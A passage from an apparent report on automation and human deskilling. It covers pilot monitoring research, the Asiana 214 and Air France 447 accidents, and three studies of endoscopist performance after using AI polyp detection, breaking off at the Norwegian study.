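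Researchers have had less success finding a pattern of looking that all pilots should copy. Lefrancois and colleagues (2016) found that the four best of twenty Airbus pilots looked longer than the rest at the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, during a hand-flown approach. In an approach flown by autopilot, however, Reynal and colleagues (2017) found that the pilots who wrongly continued to land had looked at it more than those who broke off. Mumaw and colleagues also note that the monitoring pilot looks at much the same things as the pilot flying, when ideally each would cover what the other misses.

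Billman's recordings suggest that which display is useful depends on the problem. Successful first officers seemed to shift their attention between the navigation display and the main flight display according to what they needed, while unsuccessful ones looked at both in similar proportions whatever the problem. The comparison was exploratory, with as few as four unsuccessful pilots in one case.

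A pilot can also look at a display without taking in what it shows. Before a Spanair jet crashed on takeoff in 2008, the crew went through the checklist that covers the flaps but did not notice that the flaps were in the wrong position. A record of where a supervisor looked would therefore be weak evidence that they had checked a target.

### How much practice rare failures provide

A hypothetical example shows why ordinary work teaches people so little about detecting failures. Suppose a pilot flies 600 hours a year for 30 years, or 18,000 hours in total. If failures occur independently at a steady hourly rate, the expected number of failures is 18,000 times that rate, and the chance of meeting none is e raised to minus the expected number.

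| One failure every | Expected in a year | Expected in a career | Chance of a career without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 1.2 | 36 | practically 0% |
| 5,000 hours | 0.12 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 50,000 hours | 0.012 | 0.36 | 70% |

If an autopilot fails once every 5,000 hours, a pilot gets a chance to practice about once every eight years. If engineers make it ten times as reliable, most pilots will retire without ever seeing it fail. Pilots who miss a harmless failure may never find out, so they learn nothing from it. Over the thousands of hours between failures, they learn, correctly, that checking seldom finds a problem.

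A more reliable machine can make flying safer even if it makes the pilot a worse monitor. Suppose the machine fails once every 5,000 hours and the pilot misses 10% of failures, or one every 50,000 hours. If the machine became ten times as reliable, the pilot would have to miss every failure to bring missed failures back up to that rate. But the human check becomes less valuable. An air force that justifies an automated weapon by pointing to its supervisor would be relying on that check most when it was weakest.

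Simulators can supply the missing practice. Billman's first officers met 15 problems in about two hours. At one problem every 5,000 hours, a pilot would take 125 years to meet that many. But people in a simulator expect trouble, so a crew that catches every fault in an exercise may do less well in real operations, when it has no reason to expect one.

### Training people to monitor

If monitoring is a learnable skill, learning it could make up for some of the skills that pilots lose. Training has traditionally focused on where to look. Student pilots in a light aircraft learn to scan six basic instruments, usually returning to the attitude indicator between the others. That scan is little help in an airliner full of screens, and Mumaw and colleagues had not met a pilot who claimed to have learned the best way to monitor one.

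Calls for better training in monitoring go back decades. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) argued in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* that a colleague's monitoring can be the last line of defense against an error. In slides for the NTSB, Sumwalt (2013) concluded that nothing done so far had widely improved monitoring. Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet (2014) found almost no research on how to train it in *Training Monitoring Skills in Helicopter Pilots*.

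Teaching people to move their eyes like an expert does not seem to help. In an experiment that Mumaw and colleagues review, Bellenkes (1999) cued pilots to follow an expert's scan. The pilots did not control the aircraft any better, and they stopped scanning that way when the cues ended. Beginners who instead learned how the controls affect the aircraft did much better in a later experiment, though Bellenkes had not planned that comparison and the two groups differed in other ways.

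Training that teaches pilots to understand and anticipate events has produced better results. In a European project called ESSAI, eight airline crews studied how to stay aware of a changing situation, practiced in two simulator flights, and reviewed their performance with an instructor. Eight other crews had the usual simulator training. Researchers scored all 16 crews on whether they noticed important events, understood them and thought ahead. The two groups began at similar levels, and only the crews with the ESSAI training improved. This is good evidence that training can change what crews do in a simulator, but it does not show how long the change lasts.

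Holt, Boehm-Davis and Hansberger reported on a longer American program in 2001. A regional airline rewrote one fleet's procedures so that crews had to agree on a plan for monitoring and on what they would say to each other, and it trained the crews to use the new procedures. After a year, these crews did better in evaluations than crews from a fleet with ordinary training. The researchers then tried teaching the method at a larger airline without writing it into the procedures, and those crews did worst of all. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from changing the procedures.

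Training can change pilots' behavior without improving their flying. Potter taught helicopter pilots to call out when they were 500, 200 and 100 feet from an assigned altitude. Afterwards they made more of these calls than a comparison group did, but they strayed from their altitude just as often and as far.

In Billman's 2021 experiment, pilots had an hour of training between two simulator sessions. They learned to ask what they most needed to know about the flight, find the evidence, and decide whether to act. Their average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23 out of 4, and 13 of the 19 improved. Pilots who started with the lowest scores gained the most. But there was no comparison group, and the second session came straight after the training, with the same captain. The pilots had already watched this captain make several mistakes, so they may have scored higher because they had become suspicious,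 not because of the training.

The same research group has since put similar material online. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025) gave 38 airline pilots an interactive tutorial on planning a descent and spotting problems early. Average scores on multiple-choice questions rose from 53.9% before the tutorial to 80.0% two days after it. Again, the study had no comparison group, and the pilots did not fly a simulator afterwards. Many of the questions covered concepts the tutorial had just introduced, so some gain was almost inevitable.

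The studies suggest that people can probably learn to anticipate problems and talk about them more effectively. They provide much weaker evidence that a trained person will catch a failure that comes after months without one. To test this, researchers would have to introduce a rare, unannounced fault long after the training had ended.

### Poor monitors by nature?

UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a news release about Casner and Schooler's work, suggests that people may be inherently bad at watching computers and are unlikely to improve however carefully employers select or train them. The experiment can't establish this, because Casner and Schooler did not train anyone. Their paper is more cautious. They question whether a single person is a good match for such work when lives are at stake, but also suggest that pilots might learn to manage daydreaming as they manage fatigue.

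However, Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) told pilot trainers, in a presentation called *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, that pilots cannot maintain complete awareness throughout their time on duty. Mumaw and colleagues expect little from telling pilots to stay vigilant, and instead recommend training them to set other work aside before the moments that need close monitoring. A weapon supervisor could do this before a planned strike, but an air defense crew does not choose when an attack begins.

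The other response is to redesign the job. *Humans and Automation* shares Bainbridge's objection to giving people whatever tasks are left over after automation. One improvement is a better alarm. Mumaw and colleagues found that in many accidents where pilots lost control of the aircraft, either no alarm warned them of the hazard or they didn't notice the alarm, usually because it made no sound.

But alarms for rare events are often false. Suppose a failure occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm catches every failure but also goes off by mistake on one flight in 1,000. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false. People who hear mostly false alarms tend to ignore them or switch them off, so if a weapon system constantly warned of doubtful targets, its supervisor could come to dismiss the warnings.

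Giving the watcher more responsibility may work better. When the autopilot flew the arrival in Casner and Schooler's experiment, both pilots were in effect only watching it, but the same pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time as pilot flying and 41% of the time as pilot monitoring. Monitoring pilots daydreamed about as often when their colleague was flying by hand, so the autopilot's reliability does not fully explain their inattention. Casner and Schooler suspect that the monitoring role itself makes people feel less involved. If so, a supervisor who has to approve each engagement might pay closer attention than one who can only stop it, at least while there are few enough engagements to consider properly.

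A machine can also hand work back from time to time. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss *adaptive automation*, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during the operation. This is meant to keep most of the machine's benefits while preserving people's awareness and ability to take over. Casner's earlier results fit this idea, since the pilots' minds wandered much less when they flew by hand. An air defense system could let the crew identify some of the aircraft on the screen. The crew would then practice the judgment needed to catch the machine's mistakes, without having to fire at anything.

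## Air France 447, Asiana 214 and the skill of managing automation

Before taking over from an autopilot, a pilot has to know what it is doing, which depends on its *mode*, the rule it is following at the moment. If a Boeing 777 is at 5,000 feet and the pilot wants to descend to 2,000, two of the available modes work differently. In *vertical speed* mode, the pilot selects a rate of descent, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to maintain it, and the autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the chosen airspeed. In *flight level change* mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the airspeed, and the autothrottle sets the thrust that will take the aircraft to the altitude in the selection window. The aircraft descends in this mode if the window is set to 2,000, but it climbs if the pilot has already entered 6,000 for later use.

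*Mode awareness* means knowing what the automation is doing now, why, and what it will do next. Short labels at the top of each pilot's main display show the current modes, but pilots also have to know what the labels mean. A 777 pilot could read HOLD and not realize that the autothrottle is no longer controlling the speed.

### Automation surprises

Researchers call it an *automation surprise* when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. Pilots describing these incidents tend to ask what the aircraft was doing, why, and how they got into that mode. Modes can change without a new command, for instance when the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, so a pilot who chose the right mode may be in a different one a few minutes later.

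Sarter and Woods (1993), two researchers at Ohio State University, studied the problem for NASA. They collected pilots' experiences with the flight management computer and then tested experienced pilots' understanding of it in a simulator. The pilots could use the computer in ordinary situations, but unusual events showed that they did not fully understand how it worked and had trouble keeping track of what it was doing. These problems could matter a great deal when time was short.

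Pilots learn much of what they know about automation on the job. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown passengers for about three months. They estimated that 42% of what they knew about it came from those flights rather than the classroom (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). Ordinary flights teach pilots the common combinations of modes but not the rare ones.

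### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The captain flying the plane had commanded Airbus A320s for years but was still training on the 777. The captain monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a first officer watched from a third seat.

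The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides pilots down at the correct angle was out of service. The trainee captain had never landed a 777 by eye without that signal, except in a simulator. Air traffic control told the crew to keep to 180 knots until they were five nautical miles from the runway, and during this time they descended too gradually. A common rule of thumb is that an aircraft should be about 300 feet up for every mile it has left to fly, or about 1,900 feet at 6.3 miles. At that distance the aircraft was at about 2,600 feet, and the crew reduced its rate of descent, according to passages of the accident report reproduced in Albright's *Case Study*. At five miles it was still about 400 feet too high.

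The trainee had entered 3,000 feet in the altitude window, in case they had to abandon the landing and climb away. Less than a minute later, at about 1,550 feet, he selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster. Because 3,000 feet was above the aircraft, the autothrottle began to add power for a climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Overriding the autothrottle put it into *hold* mode, in which it does not move the levers, so the engines would stay at idle until somebody pushed the levers forward or changed the mode. The displays showed HOLD, with a green box around the word for the first ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed the change.

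The crew then almost corrected the mistake by accident. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning off both flight directors and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Because the autopilot was already off, turning both flight directors off, even for a moment, would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, which would have held the target of 137 knots. The instructor turned off only the trainee's flight director, so the two were never off together, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

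At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly high, so a quick look at those two readings would have been reassuring. But the engines were at idle and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have been right. Under Asiana's rules the crew should have broken off the landing. The trainee instead raised the nose to avoid getting too low, which reduces speed when the engines are idling. Cox, one of the accident's investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots. By then the aircraft was about 90 feet up and the engines could not produce enough power in time.

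All three pilots told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and hold the speed. The trainee thought it would resume control as soon as he let go of the levers. He also thought it would add power if the aircraft reached its minimum speed, as a similar feature does on the A320. The 777 has such a feature, but it does not work in hold mode. The instructor noticed at about 200 feet that the speed was down to 120 knots and wondered whether the autothrottle was working. The observer noticed the low speed at about the same height. Rosenkrans reports that each captain believed it was up to the other to break off the landing.

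Many of their colleagues would have made the same mistake about the autothrottle. When investigators described a similar sequence of actions to Asiana instructors, one said the autothrottle would keep controlling the speed, one did not know what it would do, and two correctly said it would go into hold. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana pilots since 2006 learned only in 2012 that hold mode disabled the low-speed protection. Cox writes that another instructor had run into the problem in flight and warned students, including the trainee captain, about it. The airline never added the warning to its manuals.

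The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the crew mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, and the crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately and broke off the landing too late. It said that the system's complexity and the poor description of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training also contributed. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, made much the same complaint that Bainbridge had made thirty years earlier. He said that designers who try to compensate for unreliable people have unwittingly created new kinds of error, some more serious than the old ones, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014).

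### Air France 447

The automation on Asiana 214 worked as Boeing had designed it, but on Air France 447 it shut itself off in flight. The aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on the night of June 1, 2009. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected.

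The same fault removed the aircraft's protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. An A330's computers normally keep pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall, but they can't do this without valid airspeeds.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and soon begins to raise the nose |
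| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display works again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree |
| About 1½ minutes | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed toward 38,000 feet and lost speed. The monitoring copilot noticed the climb and told him several times to go down. He lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. When the long stall warning began, he applied full power and raised the nose again. By the time the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute and its wings were meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. None of the three pilots mentioned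 a stall, and everyone on board died.

Some of the evidence in front of the pilots was misleading. The flight director bars vanished when the speeds failed and later came back in a different mode, which called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither copilot called out the change. The BEA thinks the flying copilot may have followed the bars upward while the stall warning meant that he should descend. He said he had the impression they had speed, and at one point he pulled the thrust levers back to idle, so he may also have feared that they were flying too fast. Both copilots had been taught to associate the shaking of a stalling aircraft with excessive speed as well as stalling, although an A330 shakes like this only when it is close to stalling.

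The stall warning was confusing. The stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, at which point the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid and silenced the warning. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Much of this reconstruction is inference, because the copilots said little about what they were trying to do. The BEA could fairly easily explain why a startled pilot would pull the nose up at first, but could only offer several possible reasons why he kept doing it. It also found that other crews had reacted poorly to similar failures earlier. Almost all those that heard a stall warning had thought it surprising and irrelevant, and none had applied the emergency maneuver for unreliable airspeed while cruising.

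### Lost flying skill or failed understanding

Both accidents involved poor hand-flying. The Air France copilot's first control movements were abrupt and much too large for high altitude, where an aircraft flies close to its limits. But neither Air France copilot had trained in flying by hand at that height, since the autopilot normally flies the cruise, so this looks more like never-skilling than skill decay.

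Their ability to recognize a stall is more likely to have decayed. Pilots learn the signs and the recovery in their first hours of training. Both copilots encountered stalls again in one or two simulator sessions when they learned to fly the A320, about five years before the accident for the one flying and more than ten for the other. These sessions simulated low altitude, and the pilots expected the warning. The BEA points out that the safety system was built on the assumption that pilots would keep this fallback skill for a career with hardly any further practice. Nobody had tested these two on an unexpected stall at high altitude, so it is impossible to say whether they had forgotten the skill or were too startled to use it.

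Nearly all the 747 pilots in Casner's study did lower the nose when they got a stall warning, but they were in a simulator and knew they were being tested.

After several accidents and incidents, an internal review at Air France found that some long-haul pilots, and some pilots who had trained from scratch for the airlines, flew poorly. But the review gave much more weight to failures of awareness, decision-making and teamwork.

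At San Francisco, the trainee's handling of the controls made the loss of speed harder to feel. Pilots normally *trim* an aircraft, adjusting it so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. If a trimmed aircraft slows down, the pilot feels a new force on the column. The trainee had not trimmed and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds were hard to notice. On the A320, he had not needed to trim by hand. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides describe him as "experienced" but lacking "critical flying skills". The board thought that more hand-flying during his 777 training would most likely have helped him notice the falling speed and add power.

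Bramble also thought that the trainee was out of practice at judging a long descent without guidance, a mental skill that he said can atrophy. This is plausible and consistent with the navigation errors that Casner's pilots made, but investigators had no earlier measure of the trainee's skill.

Both crews could have saved their aircraft with easy control movements. The Asiana 214 crew had to push the thrust levers forward, and the Air France 447 crew had to push the nose down early and keep it there. Both crews failed to do this in time because they misunderstood what was happening, so misunderstanding was a more important cause than poor manual skill.

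That understanding combined new knowledge of the automation with older knowledge of how to fly. The trainee's ignorance of hold mode explains why the engines stayed at idle, but a pilot who knew nothing about it could still have seen the speed falling and added power. Cox argues that doing so should have been the crew's first priority, whatever the autothrottle was doing. Misplaced trust in the automation seems to have kept them from using knowledge that any pilot has.

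### What pilots now have to know

Two months after the Asiana crash, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body advising the FAA, delivered 29 findings and 18 recommendations on *flight path management*. The term means controlling the aircraft's path and energy (its speed and height), whether a pilot or an autopilot is moving the controls. Cox quotes the group as advising airlines to "focus the policy on flight path management, rather than automated systems", and to stress that pilots remain responsible for the path at all times.

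According to Cox's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, the FAA has since adopted this view and now considers it a mistake to base policies on automation at all. Leonidov writes that the FAA, in its 2013 guidance, also asks airlines to train pilots to switch between automated and manual flight, and that EASA's guidance is meant to balance the two.

Pilots who want to descend have to choose a mode, say it aloud, and read the display to confirm that the aircraft has accepted it. They then compare the height, speed and thrust with what the situation requires. If these don't match, they have to decide whether to select another mode, switch off part of the automation, or fly by hand. They also need to decide beforehand how large an error they will accept before they act. A Life Aloft reproduces Hart's statement that good piloting now includes "being on the lookout for surprises in how the automation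 works".

Choosing the right level of automation sometimes means using more of it. Cox and Bramble pointed out that the Asiana crew could have displayed a computed descent path on the navigation screen and had the autopilot follow it. Instead, the trainee used the wrong mode and then switched off the autopilot in a hurry.

Asiana gave its pilots little practice at this choice. Its policy was to use as much automation as possible, and pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the airline include hand-flying in training and on ordinary flights. An armed force that required its crews to leave a weapon in its most automatic mode would similarly give them few chances to learn when another mode was better.

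Some of these skills are new. On older Boeings, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle before briefly adjusting the thrust, so there was no hold mode to understand. They also didn't have to remember that an altitude entered for one purpose would change the effect of a button pressed for another.

Cross-checking is a much older skill. Pilots have always compared instruments to check that the readings make sense together, and the Air France copilots needed to do this when their airspeeds disagreed. Deciding when to take over combines the two. A pilot has to know both what the automation is about to do and what a good approach looks like to see that the automation won't produce one.

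Managing automation therefore adds to pilots' old skills rather than replacing them. International standards for pilot training also list controlling the flight path by automation and controlling it by hand as separate competencies. Pilots have had to learn new skills to manage the automation's modes while keeping most of their old ones, but airlines have sometimes trained them as if the new skills were enough.

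A weapon supervisor may likewise need two kinds of knowledge. To catch a mistaken classification, the supervisor would need both to know how the system classifies targets and to have an independent idea of what the object on the screen was likely to be.

### Why accidents are a poor measure of skill

Airline flying has become far safer as automation has spread, and the working group that Cox cites credits automated systems with a significant part in this. Two crashes do not show that automation has made flying more dangerous. The fall in accident rates does not show that pilots have kept their skills either, because engines, navigation, warning systems and training all changed over the same period, and better equipment could have prevented more accidents than weaker pilots caused.

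The accidents most relevant to hand-flying are those in which the crew loses control of the aircraft in flight. Leonidov, using figures from the airline association IATA, counts 30 of them from 2012 to 2016, of which 27 were fatal, killing 949 people. Loss of control made up about 3% of all accidents and incidents but nearly a third of the fatal accidents.

When accidents are this rare, a real change in skill can go unnoticed. Suppose pilots became worse at handling emergencies, and this raised the rate of these accidents by 20%. The expected total for five years would rise from 30 to 36. But if accidents occur independently, the difference between two five-year totals has a standard deviation of nearly 8 even when the rate hasn't changed, so an increase of 6 would look like chance.

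Sorting accidents by cause does not solve the problem. Leonidov also compiled 73 loss-of-control events from 2010 to 2024 and found that manual skill was a factor in 41 (56%). His category includes both late recognition of what the aircraft was doing and wrong movements of the controls, which the Air France and Asiana cases show are important to separate. Investigators also know how each flight ended, which can make an ordinary lapse look like a serious lack of skill.

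Most such lapses end harmlessly. The NTSB noted that crews continue to a landing in about 97% of unstable approaches, as the Asiana crew tried to do. The earlier Airbus crews who dismissed their stall warnings did not crash. An accident count leaves out these flights, along with every flight on which a pilot noticed the wrong mode and corrected it. To find out whether pilots are getting better or worse, researchers need to know how often pilots face a problem and how often they handle it well. Researchers can learn this from simulators and from recordings of ordinary flights.

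## Colonoscopy with and without AI: three studies, three results

Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, do the same examination many times a week, and clinics record what they find each time. Researchers can therefore check whether endoscopists find less on their own after a period of working with AI. A Polish team found that they did. A Japanese team found no decline and some improvement, and a Norwegian team found no lasting change.

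### What the software does and why detection rates matter

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The endoscopist is looking mainly for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. The endoscopist can usually remove them during the procedure with instruments passed through the tube.

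AI software analyzes the live video, draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and sometimes plays a sound. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the endoscopist steers the camera toward it. Endoscopists who use AI therefore still do much more of the work themselves than pilots who use an autopilot, and should be less likely to get out of practice.

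The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the *adenoma detection rate* (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) write in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to die of colorectal cancer after the examination. Henry and East (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that this is probably because a high rate reflects thorough inspection. They doubt that finding extra adenomas with AI, many of them tiny, protects patients to the same degree.

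The rate also depends on who the patients are. Suppose an endoscopist finds an adenoma in 70% of the patients who have one. If 40 of the first 100 patients have an adenoma, the ADR will be 28%. If only 32 of the next 100 have one, the ADR will drop to 22.4%, although the endoscopist is just as skilled as before.

Most research on AI in colonoscopy measures how endoscopists perform while using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which endoscopists had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Studies of everyday practice have more often found no benefit, but the largest, by Dominitz and colleagues, found one. They supplied AI to randomly selected clinics of the US Veterans Health Administration and analyzed more than 334,000 colonoscopies. ADR rose by 4 percentage points at the clinics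 with AI and fell slightly at the others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that the improvement did not depend on how skilled the endoscopists were.

It is less clear whether AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer. An analysis of US health records linked AI to a lower rate of cancers appearing between colonoscopies, nearly half the earlier rate (GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026)). But it compared AI-assisted colonoscopies with earlier practice, and other things may have changed in the meantime. No randomized trial has yet shown that AI reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

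### Poland: a lower detection rate on days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report the Polish result in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centers introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in cancer screening. The equipment switched the AI on or off by date, so endoscopists could not choose when to use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, while endoscopists were getting used to the software.

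Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for nearly 28 years on average. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they started using it, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

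After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Headlines about lost skills generally left out the results for more dangerous growths. Endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas, which are larger or closer to becoming cancer, per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. They found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, finds this reassuring, since cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small ones (UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*). But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.03 to 0.03 per colonoscopy. The true rate could have fallen or risen by about half.

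The fall was also very uneven.

| Center | ADR before AI | ADR without AI, after its introduction | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| Center 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| Center 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| Center 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| All four | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

Siddique concludes that the best endoscopists may have the most to lose, even though they gain the least from AI. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possibility, *regression to the mean*. A center that had an unusually good three months by chance would tend to return to normal afterwards, regardless of its equipment. This could help explain why the fall was largest at Center 3. But centers that began with an unusually bad three months should have improved for the same reason, and neither of the low-scoring centers did, so regression to the mean does not easily explain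 why the average for all four centers fell.

Much of the fall came from the five women among the endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons because many endoscopists performed few colonoscopies. With so few endoscopists, a change in the patients seen by two or three of them could have affected the result considerably.

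### Did the endoscopists change, or their patients?

On January 1, 2022, partway through the second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The centers gave the open appointments to patients on the waiting list who needed a colonoscopy for other reasons, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI.

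Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that this heavier workload might have tired or rushed the endoscopists (Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025)). The total workload may have grown much less than these numbers did, though, because the extra colonoscopies partly replaced screening colonoscopies, which the study excluded. A change in the patients seems a more serious problem. People who had waited months might have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centers had seen promptly.

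In the study by Budzyń and colleagues, patients in the second period were more often male and more often sedated, both of which would normally raise ADR, but they were also slightly younger, which would lower it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 barely changed the result. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and Zhou thinks unrecorded differences between the groups probably remain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the time of year could have played a part.

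In the second period, the centers found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients examined with AI. This was higher than the 22.4% rate without AI in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% rate before the centers had AI. If AI improves detection and the patients in the two periods were similar, the assisted rate should have been well above 28.4%.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If endoscopists get worse at working without AI, it will look better by comparison even if it adds little to what they could do before they started using it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the endoscopists in each trial had used AI before.

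A change in the patients would explain the same numbers more simply. The assisted rate in the second period was 1.13 times the unassisted rate, fairly close to the ratio of 1.21 in the pooled trials. If fewer patients in that period had adenomas, both rates would be lower, AI would still help about as much as usual, and the endoscopists' own ability could be unchanged. The figures don't show which explanation is right. A comparison group of endoscopists working without AI at similar Polish centers would have helped, because a drop there would have pointed to the patients or the season.

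The researchers also had no record of how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the tube. Shorter inspections on days without AI would have suggested they were searching less carefully. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Budzyń and Romańczyk sounded more confident in an interview with GI & Hepatology News, saying the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

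### Japan: three years without a decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds. The researchers then matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 2,356 in each group. None of the 53 endoscopists was a novice.

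Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported an adenoma detection rate of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without it in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract on the same patients. To look for skill decay, they kept a running score of the colonoscopies without AI. The score moved one way when an endoscopist found an adenoma and the other way when the endoscopist did not, so a steady drift meant performance was above or below an acceptable standard.

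Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before they began using the AI improved in their unassisted work, while those who began below 25% showed no significant change. The Polish pattern was the reverse, with the largest declines at the centers that had the highest initial rates. Regression to the mean would also have produced the opposite result, since people chosen for a high score usually score somewhat lower the next time.

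An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It acknowledged that the study covered only one hospital and that the team included developers of the AI system. The evidence for upskilling is weaker than the evidence against a large decline, because every endoscopist had access to AI. Good endoscopists might have kept improving over the three years even without it, and that improvement could hide a small loss caused by the AI.

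Henry and East drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data, suggesting that the boxes distract endoscopists from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the group examined with it. High-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, made up 4.6% of findings without AI and 3.0% with it.

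The difference in high-grade adenomas seems to depend on how one counts. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the counts as 79 without AI and 72 with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the rates per patient are nearly the same. The percentages differ more because they appear to be shares of all the growths found, and endoscopists with AI found many more small ones. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. But the cancers averaged about 2 centimeters across, and Okumura's team argues that endoscopists would be unlikely to overlook growths of that size, so the groups probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

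### Norway: before, during and after

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied thirteen endoscopists at three clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The endoscopists aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase and completed 5,013 in total. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000, and the researchers classed them as inexperienced.

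Instead of ADR, the researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

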